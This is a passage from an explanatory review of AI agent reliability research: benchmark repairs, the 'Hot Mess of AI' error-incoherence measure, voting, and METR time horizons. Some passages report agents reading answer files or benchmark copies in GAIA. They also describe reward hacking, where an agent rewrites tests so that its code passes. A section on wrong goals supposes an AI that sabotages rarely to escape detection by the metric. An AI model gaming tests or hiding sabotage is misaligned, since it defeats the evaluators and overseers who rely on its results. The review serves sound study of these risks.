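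GAIA had the opposite problem, because agents could find the answers. The researchers gave the agent only the question, but it could also open the folder of question files, which contained the correct answers. Some agents also went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The team removed the answers from the files, blocked the best-known copies and hid the benchmark's name, which had appeared in file locations. They also added a missing piece of software, without which agents had failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet. Differences between the preprint and the final results therefore reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

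### Objections

Accuracy might eventually get so high that nobody needs to measure reliability separately. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that for high-stakes work without human review, this would take between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to get there. They expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%, so they don't believe a straight-line extrapolation of their own reliability scores, which they concede would reach 100% in about three years.

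The tracker's results partly support the objection. The four agents with the highest reliability scores are also the four most accurate. Some of the overlap comes from the Brier score, but a buyer who knew only the accuracy figures would still have identified the same four. Accuracy is less helpful for choosing between agents that succeed about equally often. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 were about equally accurate on τ-bench, but only GPT-5.5 could give a useful warning of its failures.

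Another objection is that people sometimes want variety. A brainstorming assistant that produces the same ideas every day is consistent but not very useful. An agent that tries different routes may also find a better one, or get around an obstacle that would stop a more rigid agent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and say that users can leave out the metrics that don't suit their purpose. The conflict is small for most business tasks, because a customer wants the correct refund every time and doesn't care in what order the agent looked things up. The two metrics for actions make up only a ninth of the overall score, so dropping them wouldn't change it much.

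The evidence is also narrow, and this objection is harder to answer. Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. A scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools and feeds the results back to it. A better scaffold could catch errors or retry failed steps, which might change an agent's reliability even if the model stayed the same. The researchers acknowledge this and plan to test commercial scaffolds such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.5's different scores on the two benchmarks suggest that results on a third could differ again. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review that adopts the same four dimensions, warns that rankings of agents also shift with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. It adds two dimensions for agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory: whether they can recover from failures,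 and whether people can govern them.

The tracker's newest models are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All of them improved noticeably in accuracy, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker has no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or for the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Humanity's First Exam includes repeated attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra, but on short questions that people find easy, so it can't show whether the newest agents have become more consistent at longer work with tools.

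## Whether errors become more random as models grow

Two models can make the same number of mistakes but fail in different ways. Suppose researchers ask two models the same ten multiple-choice questions many times, and each model gets 60% of its answers wrong. Model A always answers four of the questions correctly, and on each of the other six it picks the same wrong option every time. Model B has a 40% chance of being right on every question, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random.

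Someone who asked Model B each question a hundred times and took the most common answer would nearly always be right. The same method would not make Model A more accurate, and the repetition might even make its mistakes look convincing.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured whether mistakes become more random or more systematic as models get larger and reason for longer. Mistakes became more random as reasoning got longer, but model size had no consistent effect. The research, which began in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, drew attention mainly for its conclusion that advanced AI may be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to steadily pursue a wrong goal.

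### Splitting error into bias and variance

The measurement relies on a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. Statisticians usually measure both across many models trained on different data, but Hägele and colleagues asked the same model the same question repeatedly.

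Multiple-choice answers can be averaged by writing each one as a row of numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. If the first option is correct, the correct row is (1, 0, 0, 0). Model B's average row is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2).

- Bias² adds up the squared gaps between the average row and the correct row: 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.48.
- Variance adds up *q*(1 − *q*) for each option, where *q* is how often the model picks it: 0.24 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.72.

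Model B's error is therefore 1.20. Model A has no variance. Its error is 2 on each question it gets wrong and 0 on the others, so its average is also 1.20.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts, calculated as variance divided by error. It is 0% for Model A and 60% for Model B. For a set of questions, the researchers divide the total variance by the total error. Most of their main results use a logarithm-based version of the formula, but they report that the different versions gave similar results.

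Because error-incoherence is a share, it can rise even when a model improves in every respect:

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 40% |
| Larger | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 67% |

The larger model in this example makes far fewer mistakes, including fewer random ones. Random mistakes make up a larger share of its total only because systematic mistakes fell by a larger proportion.

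On a task that an agent either passes or fails, this formula makes error-incoherence equal to the success rate. If the agent passes in a fraction *p* of its runs, its error is 1 − *p*, its bias² is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so dividing variance by error leaves *p*. An agent that fails one run in ten has an error-incoherence of 90%, even if it makes exactly the same mistake each time it fails, because an error counts as "random" in this sense if it doesn't happen on every run.

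### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They collected at least 30 samples for each question or task, in three areas:

- **Knowledge.** The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each question came with ten different sets of example questions, and the models answered three times with each set.
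- **Coding.** Agents attempted 500 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. The researchers recorded which automated tests the code passed on each run.
- **Safety.** The models answered questions about matters such as being switched off. Some were multiple-choice. Others were open-ended and had no single correct reply, so the researchers converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how widely the lists were scattered.

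When asked a safety question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt. The researchers picked this example because its answers were among the most variable in the set.

They then sorted the questions by how long the models had reasoned or how many actions the agents had taken. Longer reasoning was associated with more incoherent errors for every model and in all three areas. On GPQA, the relationship was nearly identical for Qwen3 models of every size, although the larger ones were more accurate.

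Error-incoherence rose on coding tasks that took more actions, which is surprising because agents generally did worse on those tasks. If their success rate had fallen evenly on every test, error-incoherence would have fallen too. More of the failures on long tasks must therefore have been on tests that the same agent passed in other runs.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for this, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence. Splitting the coding runs by number of actions gave the same result.

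*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that even this comparison can't show that long reasoning makes models erratic. On a question with four options, a short argument might plausibly support only one, while a long argument could support any of them. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers because of the question, whichever model answered it.

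Another result favours this kind of explanation. When the researchers allowed models more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This is the closest they came to changing reasoning length on purpose. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be a sign that a model is struggling rather than the reason its answers vary, though a company could still use it as a warning.

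### What happened in larger models

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a proxy for difficulty. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easier groups. On the hardest group, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, though the researchers call this trend noisy.

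Larger models were more accurate on every group and improved fastest on the hardest one. Both bias and variance fell there, but variance fell more slowly. Some of the rise in error-incoherence may just reflect partial progress. A question that a small model always gets wrong in the same way contributes only bias. If a larger model answers it correctly half the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise, error-incoherence on that question rises from 0% to 50% even though the model has improved.

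Mistakes in the answer key, like those in τ-bench, could also have affected the results for the easier groups of questions, though the researchers assumed the key had none. When the key is wrong, a model that keeps giving the correct answer appears to make the same error every time. The best models make few other errors on easy questions, so these mistakes would lower their error-incoherence the most.

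The researchers repeated the test with Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. Gemma 3 followed the same pattern. Llama 3 was the only family whose error-incoherence did not tend to rise with size on MMLU's hardest questions.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a similar shift when he compared the probabilities that Qwen3 models gave to possible next tokens with those of a stronger model. As model size increased from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, the variance-like part's share of the squared difference rose from 31% to 49%, although both parts shrank. This is an observed example of the arithmetic in the table above. But he measured variance across the possible tokens at one point in a text, not across repeated attempts at a task, so his result supports the general idea more than the specific finding.

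### Training models to imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also built a much simpler test, in which they controlled exactly what the model was supposed to aim for. An optimiser is a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function by taking repeated steps downhill. They trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to copy one:

1. A hand-written optimiser produced 20,000 paths down a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions. The bowl curved 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, which makes the descent harder to follow.
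2. The transformer learned to read a position, written as digits, and to write out the optimiser's next step.
3. In the test, the transformer took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. It worked from the position that its own previous step had reached, so no one corrected it along the way.

Bias measured the distance from the transformer's average end point to the bottom of the bowl, and variance measured the spread of the end points. Larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, so error-incoherence rose with model size. It also rose with the number of steps. The researchers concluded that models learn the right target before they learn to reach it reliably.

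This is the cleanest evidence that larger models make more random errors, but these transformers are very different from a chatbot. The largest Qwen3 model in the study had about 6,400 times as many parameters as the largest of them. The transformers also chose their most probable output at every step, so the variation in their errors seems to come from the different starting points, not from repeated attempts at the same task.

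The blogger RobertM objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the small models' bias came from a lack of ability. A weak model that stalls halfway down the bowl has a large, steady error, but it isn't aiming for some other point. A larger model gets further down because it is more capable, which gives little evidence about whether powerful systems will have the wrong goals, the question the researchers wanted to answer.

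The paper's remaining evidence on size is a survey from 2023. Five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how well a single goal explained their behaviour. The entities that the first group judged more intelligent tended to seem less coherent to the second. The survey is weak evidence about how AI systems fail because it records the impressions of eleven people.

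### Averaging answers

If errors are random, combining several answers should remove many of them. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, averaging *E* independent answers divided the variance by *E* and left the bias unchanged. For Model B, the effect would be:

| Answers averaged | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
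|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 27% |
| 32 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 4% |

Averaging 32 attempts works well for exam questions but often not for agents because, as the researchers acknowledge, an agent usually can't undo actions such as sending an email or deleting a customer's records.

In practice, people usually take a majority vote instead of an average. A vote gives the right answer if that answer is the most common one, but it makes errors more likely if a wrong answer is the most common. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) tested voting on plans for multi-step workflows. In 25 cases where a vote among Qwen3.5-9B's samples had chosen a wrong plan over an available correct one, a vote among fresh samples chose the same wrong plan 24 times.

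Polling different models doesn't necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models missed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

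Reasoning can make a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, gave two Qwen3 models each problem eight times with reasoning and eight times without. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem matched more often for both models on all five benchmarks. On one set of maths problems, the share of matching pairs rose from 38% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

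This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that longer reasoning goes with more random errors, because the studies measured errors differently. Althoubi compared wrong answers only with each other, while error-incoherence also counts switches between right and wrong answers. A model that is right half the time and makes the same mistake the other half has perfectly matching errors by his measure but 50% error-incoherence. He also switched reasoning on and off, whereas Hägele and colleagues mostly compared longer and shorter reasoning.

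Althoubi's figures slightly support the idea that larger models make more varied mistakes. The 32-billion-parameter model's wrong answers matched each other less often than the smaller model's did on all five benchmarks with reasoning off, but on only three with reasoning on. The two models also failed on different problems, so some of the difference may come from the problems rather than model size.

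Voting still helped about as much on the maths problems with reasoning on as with it off, achieving a quarter of the possible improvement in each case. With reasoning on, the models' mistakes were harder to correct by voting, but there were far fewer problems that the models got wrong most of the time.

### A coding agent that repeated its mistakes

*Consistency Amplifies* (Mehta, 2026) reports evidence against random failure. Mehta ran three coding agents five times on each of ten SWE-bench tasks. The best agent, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, failed 21 of its 50 runs, and Mehta attributes 71% of those failures to the agent misreading the task in the same way every time.

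The percentage is correct, but it comes from very little data. It represents 15 failed runs out of 21, and all 15 came from three tasks. The ten tasks all came from Astropy, a software library for astronomers. Mehta also classified the failures himself and knew which runs he was looking at, which he lists as a limitation.

In one of the three tasks, Astropy was silently converting one kind of data into another format, and the correct fix was to remove the code responsible. On all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning about it. GPT-5 made the same mistake. Llama-3.1-70B, the weakest agent, was the only one to succeed, because its approach varied between runs and it removed the code on one of the five.

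Mehta gives the number of successes on each task, so the pass-or-fail formula can be applied to all three agents:

| Agent | Successful runs | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 29 of 50 | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 16 of 50 | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 of 50 | 3% |

Most of every agent's error was consistent across runs, and error-incoherence didn't rise or fall consistently with ability. The estimates are slightly low because each task was run only five times, but correcting for that would not change these conclusions. Hägele and colleagues scored individual tests within each task rather than whether the whole task succeeded, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with these. Still, these results show that failures on long coding tasks aren't always mostly random.

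A larger experiment gives the same impression. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), also by Mehta, describes 1,000 runs by four agents on 50 tasks from five software projects. GPT-5 kept submitting the same sort of wrong fix on 19 tasks, and the much weaker Llama 4 did so on 33, so strong agents are not the only ones that repeat their failures. On seven tasks, at least three of the four agents failed this way, so checking an agent's work with another company's model would not always have helped. Extra instructions meant to prevent misreadings made no significant difference.

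These results fit with Rabanser and colleagues' finding that larger models are often less consistent from run to run. An agent can vary a great deal in how it does its tasks, and in whether it succeeds at some of them, yet misunderstand others every time.

### Accidents or wrong goals

Many researchers worry that a very capable AI could end up with a goal that nobody intended and pursue it persistently and skilfully. Hägele and colleagues argue that their results make this somewhat less likely relative to failures caused by erratic behaviour. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Such an accident could be just as deadly as one caused by an AI pursuing the wrong goal, but preventing it would require different measures.

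They offer two reasons to expect this. Language models have no built-in goal, so developers have to train them to pursue the right goals and to pursue them effectively, and the second might be harder. Small variations also tend to build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them.

RobertM doubts that we can learn much from error-incoherence about how dangerous a model is. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so its error-incoherence is close to 100%, but it hardly ever makes an error. He sees no reason to conclude that such a model couldn't pursue a goal that conflicts with human interests.

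Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that this would still be a much better position, because a model that departed from its training would be less likely to follow a consistent plan across copies or over time. He added that an AI secretly scheming towards its own ends would show up as bias, since it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome.

That is true only if the AI schemes on most of its runs. Suppose it does its job properly on 99% of runs and sabotages the work in the same way on the other 1%. By the pass-or-fail formula, its error-incoherence is 99%, the same as for an AI that makes a harmless slip on 1% of runs. A saboteur would have good reason to act rarely, so a high score is only weak evidence that an AI isn't scheming.

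The measure also compares separate attempts, while a dangerous plan could unfold within a single one. An AI that adopted a different wrong goal on each run, and pursued each one competently, would have high error-incoherence. In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the paper's authors agreed that they had not studied whether errors within a single run are consistent with one another. The author also conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for superintelligent AI, and that the original term, "incoherence", had caused confusion. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", although the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the ICLR conference's website still uses the old word.

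Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post, which he said the team had written too hastily, but he defended the paper. He considers the effect of task length extremely robust and the effect of model size complicated. He expects measured trends to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do, because scaling laws found in small systems have often held in much larger ones. This is a fair defence of taking measurements, but his team's results for model size show no consistent trend on which to base a forecast.

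Knowing why the errors vary would also help. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, distinguishes between an agent that loses track of something it read earlier, one that never looks for information it needs, and one whose values are wrong for the situation. It proposes repeating failed runs with the relevant information inserted just before the mistake. If the agent then acts correctly, it had probably lost track of that information. The post predicts that losing track accounts for most of the incoherence on long tasks, but reports no experiment.

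The biggest limit on the researchers' conclusion may be their own caveat about training goals. They divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They think the second kind was negligible in their tests, which had clear correct answers. They worry that it would come to dominate where developers specify a goal badly, because greater capability reduces variance and the first kind of bias but does not correct the goal.

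Suppose a company rewards a coding agent whenever its code passes the tests, and the agent learns to rewrite the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. A more capable agent might do this on every run. It would then make no errors as measured by the reward, but all of its error relative to what the company wanted would be bias. Hägele and colleagues conclude that reward hacking deserves relatively more attention, so even on their account some of the most serious failures could be consistent rather than random.

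## How success falls as tasks get longer

Agents fail more often on longer tasks, whether their mistakes are random or consistent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has measured how long a software task can get before the best agents fail half the time. That length grew from under four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to at least 16 hours for a model in 2026. The length at which agents hardly ever fail is far shorter, and researchers have only rough estimates of it.

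### Measuring tasks in human time

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate. Length here means the time a human expert needs. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

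1. Contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. If it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.
2. Each agent attempts every task several times, usually six or eight. Software marks each run as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating.
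3. METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to task length, and reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve has the formula

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon works out as h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long an agent can keep going. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. The long tasks METR has in mind are more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

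A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From minutes to sixteen hours

Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time since 2023 was 131 days on the larger collection, compared with 165 on the old one. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed.

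| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
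| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first five rows are the January estimates. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

Even specialists underestimated this growth. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in March Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

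METR's next major update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), came out on 20 November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that calls for judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A longer horizon on tasks that software can mark therefore doesn't guarantee a similar gain on other tasks.

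### Why the longest tasks are weakly measured

Of the 228 tasks in the January collection, 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those and used estimates for the other 26.

The estimates of task length are rough. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares estimated and measured lengths for tasks that have both, and concludes that 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. A task listed at 16 hours could plausibly take four. When estimates are this noisy, the longest ones also tend to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

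A few tasks can also change a model's measured horizon substantially. METR has published about 15% of its tasks, and when it left those out, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning problems that the model did very well on. Anthropic said it had not trained on them.

Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so the figure for Claude Mythos Preview is close to the limit of what the collection can measure. METR labels anything above 16 hours as unreliable on its chart.

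The growth rate seems more trustworthy than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. But counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger contractors, in which case the doubling time could be wrong too.

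### A constant risk of failure

A company usually needs an agent to succeed much more than half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggests a simple way to convert a 50% horizon into a horizon for any other success rate.

Suppose that an agent has the same small chance of failing during each minute's worth of human work, however far it has already got. To finish a two-hour task, it has to get through one hour and then another. If it survives the first hour with probability *q*, it completes both with probability *q*². In general, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The agent succeeds half the time at its 50% horizon *h*, so its chance on a task of length *t* is

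S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Radioactive decay follows the same law, with *h* as the half-life. Under this law, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Solving the formula for *t* gives t = h × log₂(1/p), where *p* is the success rate someone requires. For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the results are:

| Required success rate | Fraction of the 50% horizon | Task length |
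|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 5.2 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 0.014 | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 83 seconds |

If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. At the faster rate METR estimated in January, the delay would be a little over two years.

Ord's formula roughly matched the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model that Kwa and colleagues had tested. The model's 50% horizon was 59 minutes, from which the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15 minutes. The formula fit GPT-5 less well. METR originally estimated that model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, while the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes.

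### What the fitted curve assumes

The 25 minutes isn't a direct measurement, because it depends on the shape of METR's curve. Putting GPT-5's two original horizons into METR's formula gives a β of about 0.81, and the two curves then predict different success rates at most lengths:

| Task length | METR's curve | Constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 97% | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
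| 4 hours 34 minutes | 36% | 25% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | 24% | 6% |

METR's curve predicts lower success rates on short tasks, and higher rates on long ones, than a model with constant risk of failure. Its 99% horizon for GPT-5 would be about 29 seconds, while constant risk gives two minutes.

The curve assumes that success falls symmetrically on a logarithmic scale of task length. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the agent's success rate must fall to 20% at five times the 50% horizon. The curve also assumes that success gets very close to 100% on very short tasks. Real agents sometimes fail those tasks, and each such failure makes a steep curve fit much worse. The fitted curve is therefore shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

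METR tested how much this matters by recalculating Claude Opus 4.6's time horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on held-out tasks gave every model the same slope. It puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizons at roughly 8 hours 20 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 35 minutes at 80%. From the same 50% horizon, Ord's formula would give an 80% horizon of 2 hours 40 minutes, so the table's 5.2 hours for a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours is probably too high as well.

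### Whether the risk changes during a task

Later researchers fitted a more flexible curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), in which *s* sets the time scale. The risk of failure is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis that found *k* values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord has since dropped the constant-risk hypothesis and concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task.

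Zhao argues that METR's data can't show this, because the curve compares different tasks and some are harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of two kinds of task. Its risk is constant within each task, but its half-life is eight hours on the easy kind and one hour on the hard kind. It completes 71% of one-hour tasks overall. If that figure came from a single constant risk, the agent would complete only 6% of eight-hour tasks, but it completes 25%, nearly all of them easy. Its risk therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though it stays constant within each task.

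Repeated runs help separate these explanations. In METR's data, all of a model's runs on a task ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with only about 60% if the runs had been independent. Tasks of the same length must therefore differ greatly in difficulty. When another research team corrected for such differences, it found values of *k* above 1, which would mean the risk rises during a task.

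That correction also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a whole one-hour task. Zhao tested two openly available reasoning models in four experiments, using artificial problems whose individual steps could be checked. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the opening steps, which were the same in both versions. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the effect, though for one of the models they added only 144 tokens. An agent's record on short tasks may therefore overstate how well it will do on even the beginning of a long one.

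The horizon is also shorter when an agent must succeed every time. Zhao cites a calculation by Merlet Echavarría, based on the repeated runs, of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four attempts. This length was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, so a 16-hour horizon would fall to less than seven hours. It would be four times shorter if risk were constant and tasks of the same length were equally hard.

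### Small gains in accuracy on each step

Compounding can also work in an agent's favour. Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that a barely noticeable gain in accuracy on single steps can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. If every step has to be right and a model gets each one right with independent probability *p*, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. The number of steps it completes half the time is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*):

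| Accuracy on each step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

The model can complete runs ten times as long in the third row as in the second, but a benchmark of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, and a reader might conclude that progress had stalled. Scaling laws predict ever smaller improvements in loss, but these could still be worth paying for if they compound in this way.

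This is Ord's formula with steps in place of minutes, and it likewise assumes that one mistake ruins the task. But if a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps and then notices and fixes nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected mistake. The task length at which it has a 50% chance of success then rises from 69 steps to 693.

The steps can also fail for reasons outside the model. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, apply the formula to the websites and services that an agent relies on. If a purchase takes six steps and the services respond correctly 90% of the time at each step, it goes through without an error only 53% of the time. Their calculation leaves out retries, which would often allow the purchase to go through.

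Sinha and colleagues tested language models on long tasks made of very easy steps. To test how well the models carried out a plan without also testing how well they made one, they supplied the plan and the necessary facts. The model had a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, it looked up the words it was given and added their numbers to a running total.

Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. Accuracy on each turn also fell as the run went on, so the *p*ⁿ formula overestimated success. The difficulty of processing a longer conversation explained only part of the decline. When the researchers altered the conversation so that more of the model's earlier answers were wrong, the model made more mistakes on the next turn. They call this self-conditioning. One possible reason is that a model trained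 to continue text also continues a pattern of errors.

Letting the models reason before each answer largely removed the effect, but making them larger did not. Today's leading agents usually reason, so the effect may be much weaker in them.

Self-conditioning matters most in work where an agent can recover from mistakes. If the first mistake ruins a task, later ones don't change the result. A coding assistant can often go back and fix a bug, but a record of its failed attempts might make the next attempt worse. A company could respond by starting a new run that keeps only the correct work.

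### How reliable an agent should be

After METR released its result for Claude Mythos Preview, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that reliability has been the main problem with generative AI, and that METR's graph doesn't address it because it requires only 50% success. Models may seem close to exhausting METR's tasks at the 50% threshold, but they have plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95%.

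Marcus is right that a 50% horizon is weak evidence of when someone can leave an agent unsupervised. The trend is still some evidence about reliability, because Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were doubling at almost the same rate as 50% horizons, every 213 days compared with 212. The two rates may have diverged since. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold, while the 80% horizon grew less than fivefold, from 15 minutes to about 70. Part of that difference comes from the shape of the fitted curve, and fitting the same slope to every model removes the difference by assumption.

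METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Under the rule from drug-safety research, an agent would have to pass about 300 independent tasks of similar length without a failure to show that it fails less than 1% of the time. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of errors. If 2% of them were impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would have to report that the agent had no 99% horizon.

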